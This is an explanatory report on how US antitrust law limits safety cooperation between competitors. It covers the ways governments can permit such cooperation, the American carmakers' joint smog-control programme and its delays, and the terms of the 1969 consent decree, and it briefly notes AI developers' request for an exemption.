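# Legally permitted safety cooperation between rival companies: earlier industries and what they suggest for AI developers

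## What may rivals agree on under antitrust law, and how can a government permit more?

Antitrust law prohibits agreements and conduct that restrain competition. In the United States it rests chiefly on the Sherman Act of 1890, and it makes close cooperation between competitors legally risky, even when they want to make their products less dangerous. Rivals in several industries have wanted to cooperate for that purpose. Starting in the 1950s, American carmakers pooled their research on exhaust fumes. AI companies recently asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so that they could slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Governments have sometimes permitted such cooperation, through measures ranging from a published statement of enforcement policy to an Act of Congress.

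### The ordinary rule

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (*15 USC 1*) outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A corporation that breaks it faces a criminal fine of up to $100 million, and an individual faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison.

Read literally, the section would outlaw ordinary business, because every contract restrains somebody. For example, a mill that promises its steel to one buyer can no longer sell it to another. Courts therefore apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. This idea predates the Act. In the 1711 English case *Mitchel v. Reynolds*, the seller of a bakery had promised not to compete with the buyer in the same area for a limited time. The court upheld the promise. Few people would pay much for a bakery without such a promise, and the public lost only a little competition for a while.

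American courts use two tests for agreements between competitors. Under one, the rule of reason, a court weighs an agreement's harms against its benefits, counting only effects on competition in both cases. *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000), from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the U.S. Department of Justice, describes how the two agencies applied this test. They compared the market under the agreement with the market without it, and asked whether the agreement made it easier to raise prices or to reduce output, quality, service or innovation. They considered the companies' business purpose, their market shares and how far they could still compete on their own. If the agencies found harm, they asked whether the agreement was reasonably necessary to achieve benefits likely to offset it. Two companies that build a joint laboratory because each has half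 of the needed skills have a good chance of passing this test.

Other agreements are per se illegal, which means that a court condemns them without considering their reasons or effects. The standard case is price-fixing between rivals, and others are bid-rigging, dividing up customers or territories, and limiting output. Once a plaintiff has proved such an agreement, the companies cannot argue that the price was fair or the purpose good.

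An output restriction is an agreement between competitors to make, develop or sell less, or later, than each would alone. It is the legally riskiest kind of agreement for companies with a safety purpose. Price-fixing is just as illegal, but companies seldom need it to make a product safer, whereas holding back a hazardous product may be the entire safety measure. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football, the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn output limits outright "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a pact to hold back works best with firm commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating, but that each of these is also evidence that an agreement exists.

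The per se rule has narrow exceptions. The agencies' guidelines applied the rule of reason to a normally forbidden term if it was a reasonably necessary part of a real pooling of work. Courts have done the same where they had little experience with a type of arrangement, or where the product could not exist without restraints among competitors. The usual example is football, where teams have to agree on the size of the field and the number of players before they can sell a match.

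Section 1 also applies only to agreements. A company that delays a product on its own judgment does not violate it, and neither do five companies that each decide separately to delay, provided they have no understanding with one another, written or unwritten.

### Who can sue, and for how much

The Justice Department can bring criminal and civil antitrust cases, and the FTC can bring civil ones. State attorneys general can sue under federal antitrust law on behalf of their residents and can also enforce their own states' antitrust laws. Private parties who have suffered a loss can also sue, and the FTC notes in its guide to the enforcers that businesses and individuals seeking damages bring most antitrust suits.

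Congress wanted to encourage private antitrust suits, which are expensive to bring, so a plaintiff who wins collects treble damages, three times the proven loss. The Supreme Court, quoted in an FTC paper on private enforcement, explained that the prospect of triple recovery encourages injured people to act as "private attorneys general".

Suppose four manufacturers agree to hold back a new component for a year. Customers who had to keep buying the older, costlier part prove in court that the agreement cost them $100 million. Under *Suits by persons injured*, a section of the U.S. Code (2024), the customers "shall recover threefold the damages", so the judge awards them $300 million, plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. If the manufacturers gained exactly what their customers lost, the agreement leaves them $200 million worse off, before legal costs and any criminal fine.

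Suppose the Justice Department had told the four manufacturers beforehand that it would not sue. That promise would cover only the Department's own cases. It would remove the realistic threat of a federal prosecution, but customers could still sue for the $300 million, because their right to sue comes from a statute and the Department cannot waive it. A state attorney general answers to a different government and may take a different view. The promise is not permanent even at the federal level, because enforcement priorities can change between administrations or within one, as Felstead (2025) observes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

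Felstead thinks most joint safety work would probably survive the rule of reason, but he worries that companies will avoid such work rather than risk a challenge. The agencies conceded something similar in 2000, when they wrote that a perception of hostility "may deter the development of procompetitive collaborations". It is hard to know how much cooperation the law has deterred, because the evidence consists largely of statements by companies and officials. Companies that ask for legal protection have an interest in saying that the law deters them.

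### The engineers' safety defence

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1978) is the leading case on whether the manufacturers could defend their delay by arguing that it protected the public.

The National Society of Professional Engineers had about 69,000 members, some 12,000 of them consulting engineers who designed bridges, office buildings, airports and factories. A section of its code of ethics adopted in 1964 forbade members to give prospective clients price information that would let them compare engineers. The client was supposed to choose an engineer on background and reputation, and only then negotiate the fee. If they couldn't agree, the client could start again with another engineer. An engineer whose client insisted on competing bids had to withdraw.

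The government sued in 1972. The Society admitted the essential facts but defended the ban as a safety measure. It argued that good design takes costly testing and calculation, and that it is cheaper for an engineer to specify an inefficient structure than to work out the best one. If engineers had to bid against each other, they would lower their fees and then do less of this work. Clients would hire the lowest bidder regardless of competence, and the resulting buildings would put the public at risk.

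The trial court rejected this defence without deciding whether bidding had in fact led to unsafe work, and the Supreme Court agreed that no such finding was needed. The justices accepted that competition might sometimes lead a supplier to sell something defective. But the Society's argument worked only if the ban kept fees higher, so the defence confirmed the harm to competition that the government alleged. The justices called it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under the rule of reason, they wrote, a court considers a restraint's effect on competition, not every reasonable argument in its favour, and a defendant cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is the danger.

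They gave two further reasons. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all hurt people when badly made, so an exception for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". And Congress had already chosen competition, assuming that buyers who can choose among rival offers get better safety and better prices. An industry that thinks it is a special case has to persuade Congress, as farm cooperatives, insurers and newspapers had done.

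The ruling still allowed an engineer, acting alone, to refuse to quote a price before understanding the job. The Court noted that lower courts had upheld sales restrictions related to product safety when they did not harm competition. It also left the Society free to ask the trial court to allow a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, would have left open whether the rule of reason could ever count benefits other than increased competition when applied to a profession. He still voted against the Society because its ban was far too broad, preventing clients from comparing prices even after they had given several engineers full details of the project.

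Later courts have not widened that opening much. NSPE's *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025), a retrospective in the Society's magazine, reports that the Society deleted the bidding ban after the ruling. It also reports that the Supreme Court relied on the decision again in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), when college sports authorities tried to justify limits on athletes' education-related benefits. The Court again said that those who wanted an exception should ask Congress for one.

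The Society cited a federal law, the Brooks Act, as proof that its ban was reasonable, because the law required the government to choose its own engineers in much the way the Society preferred, on qualifications before price. The Court answered in a footnote to its 1978 opinion that a buyer's decision not to seek bids gives the sellers no right to impose the same decision on every other buyer. Congress could lawfully prescribe for government purchases much the same practice that competitors could not lawfully agree on among themselves.

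### How a government can permit more

Permissions differ in how much legal risk they remove. **Agency guidance**, in which enforcers explain how they will judge a class of arrangements, removes the least. It may include a safe harbor, a defined kind of conduct that the agencies will not treat as a violation. The 2000 guidelines had two for ordinary cases, one for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 per cent of the market and one for research where at least three independent rival efforts existed. Neither is much use to an industry with a handful of leaders. Agencies can also easily withdraw guidance. They withdrew the 2000 guidelines in December 2024 and opened a public inquiry into a replacement in February 2026, when the FTC complained that the withdrawal had left businesses "in the dark". They were still working on the revision in July, according to the U.S. Chamber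 of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

A **business review letter** is more specific than guidance because it addresses a particular planned arrangement. Companies describe their plan to the Justice Department, which replies by saying whether it intends to challenge the plan. The FTC issues advisory opinions for a similar purpose. But like guidance, the letter establishes only what the agency intends to do.

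Anything stronger requires legislation. **Reduced damages** leave the companies open to suit but lower the amount they pay if they lose. Under the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 and its later amendments, a research joint venture that notifies the agencies can limit its liability to the plaintiff's actual loss, and courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. The Act's definition of a joint venture excludes most agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of products.

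An **affirmative defence** can defeat an antitrust claim, but the accused company must prove that it met the conditions. The Defense Production Act gives this defence to companies that act under a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors under section 708. A **full exemption** takes the conduct outside antitrust law. Congress wrote one into the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which let companies exchange information about cyber threats without violating any antitrust law. The exemption covers only what the Act defines as a cyber threat, so lawyers argue instead about what meets that definition.

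A **legal mandate** is the strongest option. If a statute orders every company to stop at a certain point, a company that stops is obeying the law, so a plaintiff has no conspiracy to challenge. A mandate also binds companies that would have refused to sign a voluntary agreement.

For the four manufacturers and their customers' proven loss of $100 million, the differences come to this:

| Permission | Who grants it | What the customers could still win |
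|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Justice Department and FTC, for a class of arrangements | $300 million |
| Business review letter | Justice Department, for one described plan | $300 million |
| Reduced damages | Congress, for qualifying ventures that notify the agencies | $100 million, if the venture fails the rule of reason |
| Affirmative defence | Congress, for companies that meet set conditions | Nothing, if the companies prove they met them |
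| Full exemption | Congress, for a defined kind of conduct | Nothing, if the conduct fits the definition |
| Legal mandate | Congress, or a regulator acting under a statute | Nothing for doing what the law required |

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about AI companies that coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption, the strongest form of permission, and many would have welcomed guidance or review letters. One reason was that agencies can correct bad guidance faster than Congress can repeal a bad statute. Another was that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. One panellist thought that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents even the agencies from weighing safety benefits against lost competition. The Chamber, a business lobby, published the answers without names or a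 count, so they are better evidence of the arguments than of how opinion divides. The flexibility that the panel liked also allowed the agencies to withdraw the 2000 guidelines.

A consent decree is a court order that settles a government lawsuit on agreed terms, without a trial. The "consent" is the defendant's agreement to those terms, not the government's permission to cooperate. Normally, the company promises to stop doing what the government sued over. The 1969 decree against the American carmakers, for example, forbade them to go on cooperating as they had.

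### Two predictions about safety

Whether a government ought to permit more depends on what companies do with the permission, and there are two opposing expectations.

One argument for allowing cooperation is that it speeds safety work. Companies that share costs and findings need not each pay for the same experiment or repeat each other's accidents, and the agencies accepted in 2000 that joint research can bring products to market sooner. Cooperation may also remove the fear of being undercut. A manufacturer that adds a $50 safety device that buyers will not pay for loses sales to rivals that leave it out. If they all add it, none loses sales to the others. Felstead takes the general form of this argument from the AI researcher Amanda Askell and colleagues, who describe a race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem in which every company would be better off if all were careful,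 but each sees an advantage in being less careful than the rest.

Cooperation may instead stall safety work, because it removes the chance that one company will get ahead and force the others to follow. A company that expects to share any invention with its rivals and to install it no earlier than they do has little reason to hurry. The same guidelines that praised joint research also warned that collaborations can reduce innovation and limit independent decision-making.

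Whether a joint commitment to adopt a safety measure helps depends largely on what happens to the company that moves first. If buyers are indifferent and no regulator is watching, the first mover only bears the cost, and a joint commitment helps. If buyers value safety, or a regulator can point to one working device and require it of everyone, moving first puts pressure on the whole industry, and an agreement to move together removes that pressure. A single agreement can have both effects when it pools research and also fixes the release date. The most useful evidence is therefore when a working device existed, when a company first offered it for sale, and whether anyone who could have offered it sooner waited because of the agreement.

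## Did the automakers' joint smog programme delay pollution controls?

The joint programme probably did delay pollution controls, although the well-documented delays are short, mostly a model year or less, and no court ever ruled on them. From 1953 until the government sued in January 1969, American carmakers worked on smog control jointly, sharing research and patents. They also agreed to announce and install anti-smog devices at the same time, and the best evidence of delay concerns this agreement.

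Most of the inside evidence comes from a confidential memo in which Justice Department lawyers recommended criminal charges, after a grand jury investigation that began in 1966. The Department filed a civil suit instead. Representative Phillip Burton of California later obtained the memo and put it in the Congressional Record (1971). The memo is one-sided, because prosecutors chose the excerpts it quotes to persuade their superiors and the companies never answered them at a trial. But many of the excerpts come from the companies' own minutes and letters, which are better evidence than the lawyers' conclusions.

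### The programme and its rules

In the early 1950s the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit showed that sunlight turns unburned petrol vapour and nitrogen oxides into smog, so cars became a leading suspected cause of the smog in Los Angeles. Kenneth Hahn, an elected supervisor of Los Angeles County, began writing to the carmakers' presidents in February 1953. The first replies were mostly dismissive, according to *Before the Muskie Act*, a chronology on the car-history website Ate Up With Motor. That December the Automobile Manufacturers Association, whose members built about 99 per cent of American cars, trucks and buses, set up a committee of engineers to study the problem. The committee reported to the companies' engineering vice-presidents, who reported to the association's board, where the heads of the companies sat.

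In May 1954 Charles Heinen of Chrysler asked whether a company that found a solution should tell the others or "scoop" them. Most of the engineers' committee disliked the idea of going alone, according to an association document quoted in the Congressional Record, but they recognised that accepting devices jointly might raise serious legal problems. That November a Ford engineer wrote that, whatever the lawyers decided, "it would not hurt for us to be competitively prepared".

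Under a cross-licensing agreement dated 1 July 1955, each company let the others use its smog-control patents free of charge. If one company bought a patent for more than $300, the others had to share the cost to use it. If one took a licence from an outside inventor, the others could get one at the same royalty. An outsider who brought an idea to any of the companies had to sign a waiver so that the joint committee could examine it.

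William Scherer, who managed the association's patent department, told the grand jury that under the royalty rule, an inventor who agreed on 10 cents a device with one carmaker could not charge the next one more. Scherer accepted that the 10 cents became a ceiling, but he thought the inventor would gladly take it in return for the extra volume. The companies dropped the compulsory committee review in 1957, on legal advice. Two years later, the association's patent committee still disapproved of any meeting with an outsider who had not signed the waiver.

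The companies reached an understanding about adoption dates separately from the 1955 agreement, which set no dates. In January 1958 the engineering vice-presidents endorsed "a single announcement and a uniform adoption date" for any smog device, after the engineers' committee had told them that no company should expect to profit from being first. Scherer testified that no company would go ahead with a device unless all the others could do so too. He added that the understanding could also speed up adoption, because it pressed some companies into installing a device before they felt ready.

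Officials knew about the joint research, and some encouraged joint action. A Chrysler vice-president described the cooperation in an April 1955 speech and said sharing knowledge could sometimes solve a public problem faster than competing. General Motors, the other carmakers and the association said in their joint *Brief in Opposition to Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970) that the companies had started the programme under pressure from California officials. In 1962 the Los Angeles County supervisors urged the association to get every company to modify its engines as Chrysler was doing. But these officials wanted cleaner cars, and nothing in the companies' account suggests that any official approved a rule against any company going first.

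Fifteen states claimed in the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970) that they had known nothing of a conspiracy before January 1969, although Los Angeles County had publicly called for a federal investigation four years earlier. The states had a legal reason to claim this, since discovering the conspiracy later would give them more time to sue.

### Crankcase devices

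Before any controls existed, roughly a quarter of a car's pollutants came from the crankcase and 50 to 60 per cent from the exhaust, according to expert estimates in the Congressional Record. The rest was fuel evaporating from the tank and carburettor.

Crankcase emissions were the easy part of car pollution to control. In a petrol engine, some gas leaks past the pistons into the crankcase, the housing around the crankshaft. Most cars released this "blow-by" through a tube under the engine. Positive crankcase ventilation instead uses the engine's suction to draw the gas back in and burn it. The US Army was already fitting such systems by 1942 to protect engines from sludge and corrosion, according to Ate Up With Motor's *Science, Skullduggery, and Bad Faith*.

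Nobody had much reason to use the device against smog before 1959. In a 1952 study, blow-by made up no more than 5 per cent of emissions, even in worn engines. Then General Motors (GM) researchers tested five cars and estimated that blow-by accounted for 40 per cent of an engine's hydrocarbons, the unburned fuel that helps to form smog. Researchers at an oil company thought the share might be 10 to 25 per cent. In federal tests on 13 cars, it was 24 per cent for six-cylinder engines and 33 per cent for V-8s. Even at the lower figures, there was a good case for the device, which cost the buyer $5 to $10.

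GM took its finding to the association in July 1959. The 1955 cross-licence did not cover crankcase devices, so GM could have installed them alone and kept the advantage, as the Justice Department lawyers pointed out. Instead the companies widened the licence, and on 30 November they announced that all 1961 models sold in California would have the device. The 1961 models went on sale in autumn 1960, so the whole industry went from a laboratory result to production in little more than a year. This is the best example of the joint programme working as the companies said it would.

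Their reason for announcing it so early was less public-spirited. Two weeks before the announcement, when testing was still incomplete, a research director at American Motors wrote that it would "possibly slow down any regulatory action" on exhaust fumes. He also hoped it would deter Governor Pat Brown from calling a special session of the legislature, but Brown called one anyway.

The device came later outside California, and the case for delay is stronger there. In January 1961 a Ford engineer reported that a colleague saw no reason why it could not go on every 1962 model. In an association task group that month, American Motors and Studebaker-Packard agreed to release it for all their 1962 cars. Chevrolet's chief engineer wrote that GM's divisions could do it if company policy required it, but would not do so willingly. None of them did. In June the association asked its members for reasons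 not to make the device standard, and a GM engineer noted that it was "specifically looking for problems that will justify a negative decision".

The companies then set a date under federal pressure. Abraham Ribicoff, the health secretary, warned in August 1961 that he would seek legislation unless they agreed by January to install the device nationwide by the 1964 model year. On 6 December the association's board decided to install it from the 1963 model year. That was a year earlier than Ribicoff had demanded, but a year later than several of the companies' engineers had thought possible.

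The agreement may not explain that whole year. Ate Up With Motor interprets the task-group vote more cautiously, as a statement that two smaller companies could install the device if needed. Those companies might not have installed it alone, and GM plainly did not want to. Ford later removed the device from most of its 1964 models except where state law required it, which suggests that a company acting alone could be just as reluctant.

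A smaller episode gives better evidence, because one company was ready and then waited. The first crankcase systems were mostly "open" and still released some gas when the engine worked hard. A closed system sent that gas back through the air cleaner. In December 1962 California's regulators adopted a rule that in effect required closed systems on 1964 cars. Chrysler had planned to fit them from the start of 1964 production, but in January 1963 one of its engineers wrote in an internal memo that the company could do nothing more alone "because of Chrysler's commitment to handle this on an industry basis."

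In March a GM executive reported that Chrysler had called to say it was pulling back its plans. It would now wait until 1 January 1964, and then install closed systems only if the law required them. He told GM's divisions not to change anything either, because doing so would weaken the industry's position in California. An American Motors engineer warned that putting closed systems on early 1964 cars for New York, which also wanted them, would "run afoul" of association policy. The companies hoped to delay the systems until the 1965 models, but California refused. Because of the agreement, Californians who bought Chryslers went without an inexpensive improvement for a few months. Errol Gay, a consultant whom the prosecutors considered an apologist for the industry, testified that carmakers could have fitted closed systems before 1938.

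### Exhaust controls and the outside firms

Exhaust was harder to control. In December 1959 California's health department set limits that required an 80 per cent cut in exhaust hydrocarbons and a 60 per cent cut in carbon monoxide. A law signed in April 1960 created a Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board to test devices. The limits would become binding one year after the board approved two devices.

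The state had a legal reason to make the requirement depend on a working device. In 1953 the Los Angeles County counsel had advised Hahn that a requirement to fit control devices would be void until a satisfactory one was on the market. But this condition gave carmakers a reason not to have one, and their promise that nobody would go first made it safer to hold back. Only a company that was outside the promise, or that broke it, could trigger the requirement by producing a working device.

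Chrysler came close to breaking it. Its Cleaner Air Package used a leaner fuel mixture and changed the spark timing, partly with a new valve. In October 1961 Heinen told a visitor from the chemical company Du Pont that if Chrysler sought approval alone, the rest of the industry would severely chastise it. By March 1962 Chrysler's engineers had concluded that the package could meet the California limits. The company applied for approval in October 1963 and delivered about 1,000 cars fitted with it to Los Angeles County in 1964.

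Chrysler briefly benefited from being first. The county announced that it would buy only Chryslers with the package for its fleet of 4,000 vehicles. Ford's president complained in a handwritten note that Chrysler was getting the publicity and the sales "while giving up nothing". Ford then offered the county cars with its own exhaust controls for 1965. But according to a Ford engineer's notes of a meeting in February 1964, Chrysler's management regretted that things had gone so far and wanted to cooperate again.

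By then the companies had a joint target. In January 1964 their engineering vice-presidents resolved to meet the California limits with the 1967 models, and on 10 March, a day before a meeting of the state board, the association announced that date. A confidential Ford memo from June, quoted in the Congressional Record, suggests that the date did not reflect engineering limits. Ford was telling California that it would be ready for the 1967 models while preparing internally for 1966, and the memo's author recommended that 1967 "remain our public posture".

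On 17 June 1964 the board approved four devices, all from firms outside the car industry. Three were catalytic converters and the fourth was an afterburner, which burns the remaining fuel in the exhaust. The approvals made exhaust controls compulsory on 1966 models. In August the four big carmakers announced that they would meet the deadline after all, a year ahead of their joint target. GM, Ford and American Motors would pump air into the exhaust to burn off the leftover fuel, and Chrysler would use its package. GM had produced the air pump in only five or six months of urgent work in early 1964.

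No carmaker used any of the four outside devices on a new car. The Justice Department lawyers concluded that they could not prove a boycott, though this looks like one. J. B. Askew, a member of the California board, testified that the carmakers' own systems worked better. He said the board had not been satisfied with the catalytic converters but had approved them to force the carmakers to act. This tactic was hard on the suppliers, who had spent millions of dollars. In 1967 the state health department observed that the industry's rejection of outside technology had removed much of the carmakers' incentive to develop devices further.

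The carmakers' systems did not perform especially well either. Ate Up With Motor describes state tests of 532 cars from the 1966 model year, in which more than half exceeded at least one limit. Emissions of nitrogen oxides, which California did not yet regulate, had gone up. The companies blamed poor maintenance. These results somewhat support the view that exhaust controls needed more time, though the companies had no plan to spend an extra year improving them.

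The table sets out the main dates, taken from the Congressional Record, Ate Up With Motor and the companies' brief.

| Control | Technically available | California required | Companies installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open crankcase system | On army vehicles by 1942; GM tested it against smog in 1959 | 1963 or 1964 models (sources differ) | 1961 models in California; 1963 models nationwide |
| Closed crankcase system | On some military and heavy trucks in the 1940s; California approved two for cars in December 1962 | January 1964 | January 1964 in California; 1968 models nationwide, under federal rules |
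| Exhaust control | Chrysler judged its package good enough in March 1962; California approved four outside devices in June 1964 | 1966 models | About 1,000 county cars in 1964; 1966 models in California; 1968 models nationwide, under federal rules |
| Evaporation control | GM applied for a patent in 1960; Esso demonstrated a charcoal filter in 1966 | 1970 models | None before the 1969 suit |

### The government's case, the defence and the private suits

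The government's complaint of 10 January 1969 attacked more than joint research. According to the states' complaint, which follows it closely, the companies agreed not to compete in developing, making and installing pollution-control devices, or in buying patents from outsiders. They also allegedly restricted publicity about their research and agreed to install devices only on a common date, which they tried to push back at least three times. Two of these attempts were the crankcase episodes of 1961 and 1963, and the third concerned exhaust controls. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, a news report on the suit, adds that the government accused executives of lying when they called it "technologically impossible" to equip all 1966 models.

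The companies answered that competition could not have produced pollution controls, because buyers would not pay for a device that raised a car's price and could make it run worse. When the programme began, there was also no regulation, and nobody could reliably measure a car's emissions. General Motors and its co-defendants argued that the industry had to work together, and with the government, on such problems. They also complained that the suit left engineers afraid that ordinary technical cooperation might be a crime.

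The automakers had a point about measurement. The association's engineers surveyed Los Angeles traffic in 1956 and designed a standard driving cycle for testing exhaust, and California modelled its first official test on it. No carmaker would have gained much by doing this alone, and regulators could hardly have set a limit without an agreed test. But this argument supports the joint research better than the shared dates for introducing controls, because companies can agree on how to measure smog without agreeing that nobody may sell a cleaner car first.

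No judge decided between the two accounts. A consent decree ended the government's suit on 29 October 1969 and stopped most of the cooperation. The *Modified Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1982) confirms that the companies admitted nothing and the court made no findings.

States, cities and private citizens had already begun to file their own suits, 17 within about a year. They wanted damages, which the court would have trebled, and most also wanted the companies to fit controls to used cars at their own expense. Eighteen states asked the Supreme Court to hear their claims directly. In 1972 the Court, in an opinion by Justice Douglas, left the dispute to the lower courts. In 1973 the federal appeals court for the western states rejected the damages claims but asked the trial judge, Manuel Real, to decide whether the plaintiffs could get an order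 to clean up the cars.

Judge Real (1973) dismissed 34 cases against the automakers in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*. For the purpose of his ruling, he assumed that the companies had agreed to delay devices that they knew about or could readily produce. But he held that an antitrust court can only restore competition, and the plaintiffs wanted cleaner air. He said they were trying to "squeeze a nuisance body into an antitrust form". He also noted that the cross-licence was not illegal in itself.

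In the same ruling, Real recorded the plaintiffs' concession that they were not trying to prove any specific delay in developing devices, or any conspiracy against outside manufacturers. Defenders of the programme can fairly cite this, because the plaintiffs had been able to inspect nearly all the documents from the government's investigation and would have had good reason to use any clear proof of a long delay. But the plaintiffs did not concede that there had been no delay. They still contended, for example, that the companies could have fitted crankcase devices to 1960 models, though that claim is weak because those cars went on sale only months after GM's discovery. The concession may also have been tactical, because the plaintiffs wanted a quick ruling on whether the court could order a clean-up at all.

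### How much did the agreement matter?

Some of the delay would have happened without the joint programme. The science was uncertain until the late 1950s, and until 1959 hardly anyone thought crankcase fumes were important. Exhaust controls were expensive compared with a $10 crankcase valve. Most of all, buyers did not want them. In a letter probably written in 1958, the head of GM's fuels research said that a company could not justify exhaust devices "on a business basis" and that the only hope of a return was a law requiring them. In December 1963 a Ford engineer told an inventor's assistant that if GM and Chrysler did not control their exhaust, "we can do nothing and be competitive".

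A joint commitment can remove that fear of being undercut, and the companies could have made one by using their common adoption date to introduce controls earlier. They arguably did so for the 1961 California crankcase device. On the three later occasions that the government listed, they used the common date to delay controls.

The effect of **shared patents** is the hardest to establish. The terms of the 1955 agreement are known, and they plausibly weakened the incentive to invent. At a meeting of the association's patent committee in April 1955, one participant asked how much a cooperative arrangement could achieve compared with strict competition. But the Justice Department lawyers only called it "likely" that the agreement explained the companies' lack of interest in new approaches, and they conceded that no significant patents on smog devices were known in the early years. Chrysler developed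 its package despite having to share it. Sharing also helped later, when some rivals replaced their air pumps with Chrysler's cheaper approach without paying royalties. The royalty ceiling probably reduced what outside inventors could hope to earn, but four groups of firms still built devices that California approved.

The evidence that the companies formed a united front toward regulators is much stronger. Their own letters and minutes describe announcements timed to slow regulation, requests for technical objections, and a public date that Ford did not believe in. How much this achieved is less clear. California passed its exhaust law, required closed crankcase systems and brought exhaust controls forward to 1966, each time against the industry's wishes. The companies may have had more influence where officials knew less. In 1961 their association completed a report on evaporating fuel,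 which showed that some cars lost far more than others, but its members did not clear the report for release to California until March 1965. By then the state had set its first evaporation limits, for 1970 models. Earlier release might have led to earlier limits, though nobody has shown that it would have.

The evidence is strongest for **joint timing**. Minutes from 1958 and 1962, Scherer's testimony and the companies' letters all describe the same understanding. Real, who had the results of largely completed evidence-gathering, also wrote that the companies had agreed not to offer a finished device to the public without everyone's consent. A Chrysler engineer gave the agreement as the reason for holding back the closed crankcase system.

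The evidence of delay is good but incomplete for exhaust controls, where a delay would have mattered most. In June 1964 Chrysler told engineers from TRW, a parts supplier, that it could put its exhaust-control package on all its 1965 cars if required. It waited until the 1966 models, when the other carmakers also added controls. This may have been a delay of one year for one large carmaker, and perhaps longer for the rest of the industry, which might have had to follow Chrysler. Without a law, Chrysler might still have sold cars with the package only to Los Angeles County. But the county's order had led Ford to make a competing offer within about a year, which was more progress on exhaust controls than the joint programme had made in the previous ten years.

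## What did the 1969 consent decree forbid, and where has the line been drawn since?

The 1969 decree forbade American carmakers to agree on when they would install pollution controls. For ten years it also stopped them from exchanging confidential technical information and from making most joint statements to regulators. They could still share basic research and test methods. A court relaxed many of these terms in 1982 but kept the ban on agreeing on installation dates. In 2021 European regulators made a similar distinction when they fined German carmakers for agreeing not to compete on cleaner diesel exhaust.

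### The terms of the decree

The 1969 decree bound General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It set a general ban on conspiring to hold back the development, manufacture, installation or sale of pollution controls, then listed eight kinds of agreement that the companies could not make with each other or with any other manufacturer of vehicles or controls. The original text is in an appendix to the State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970). The Justice Department's website has the looser 1982 judgment instead.

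The clause on **timing** barred the companies from agreeing to "delay installation of Devices or otherwise restrain individual decisions as to installation dates". Read literally, the second half also covers a promise to install something early on a common date, such as the companies' 1959 announcement about crankcase devices in California.

The clause on **confidential information** allowed some sharing to continue. It barred the companies from exchanging unpublished company policy and unpublished information about applied work, such as how to build a device or make it cheaper. It did not cover basic research into the causes and effects of emissions, or methods of measuring them. The companies could also exchange what they needed to test advanced prototypes, if they used it only for that. A General Motors chemist could explain to Ford how exhaust turns into smog, but could not describe the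 valve that General Motors was designing to reduce it. The chemist could still publish the design, because the ban did not apply to anything a company had released to the press or presented at an open engineering meeting.

The ban on **joint statements to regulators** applied to federal safety standards as well as emission standards. The companies could still comment together on an agency's legal authority, on the scientific need for a standard or on test procedures. Without the agency's written permission, they could not jointly discuss whether any of them could meet a standard, or by what date. They also could not agree to withhold their individual views.

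The clauses on **patents** required the companies to leave the 1955 cross-licence within 120 days and barred them from replacing it with another that covered future inventions. They could no longer jointly value an outsider's patent or insist that every carmaker get the best terms any of them had obtained. They had to license the existing patents in the pool to anyone who asked, charging only to cover royalties they themselves owed to others. The association also had to open its technical reports from the previous two years to outsiders. In return, anyone who patented an invention based on those reports had to offer the carmakers a licence at a reasonable royalty.

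Ordinary business deals remained legal. One carmaker could sell another a particular product, license an existing patent, or sell a specific piece of confidential know-how. All of them could work with a small manufacturer, meaning one with no more than 2 per cent of world vehicle production. They could exchange information abroad where they needed it to meet a foreign emission law, and the government could give written approval to any other agreement. A company could therefore buy the help it needed, but the main clauses prevented a standing arrangement in which all the companies knew each other's plans.

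The bans on exchanging information and on joint statements were due to expire after ten years unless the court extended them. The other prohibitions had no end date.

### A settlement without a trial

The government and the companies negotiated for eight months. According to the State of Washington's brief, Attorney General John Mitchell said that a trial might take ten years and would delay the Justice Department's efforts to end the alleged conspiracy. A lawyer for General Motors later told a court that the companies had settled so that their experts could work on the technical problem instead of the litigation.

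The Department published the proposed decree on 11 September 1969, and many states, cities and pollution-control districts objected at a hearing on 28 October. Some, including New York City, Los Angeles County and four eastern states, asked to join the case. The American Civil Liberties Union also asked to join, and so did an inventor who wanted the court to make the carmakers buy his smog device.

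Everyone who asked to join the case, except the inventor, wanted to claim treble damages. A government victory at trial would have helped them, because later plaintiffs could use the judgment as initial proof that the companies had broken the law, and the companies would have to rebut it. A consent decree gave them no such proof. If there was no trial, the objectors wanted the companies to admit liability in the decree, but the companies said they would not settle on those terms.

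In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), Judge Jesse Curtis refused to let any of the objectors join the case. He held that the government did not have to fight a case to the end just to help private plaintiffs, who could still bring their own suits. He thought the decree immediately gave the government nearly everything it could have won at trial. He also warned that the objectors were assuming the government would win, which was far from certain because the case rested on "a novel and unadjudicated theory".

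The grand jury had gathered a great deal of evidence over 18 months before disbanding without an indictment. Curtis ordered the Justice Department to keep this material, and damages claimants could subpoena it if they showed good cause. Many objectors had wanted a fuller, public record, but the order gave later plaintiffs a way to build their own cases.

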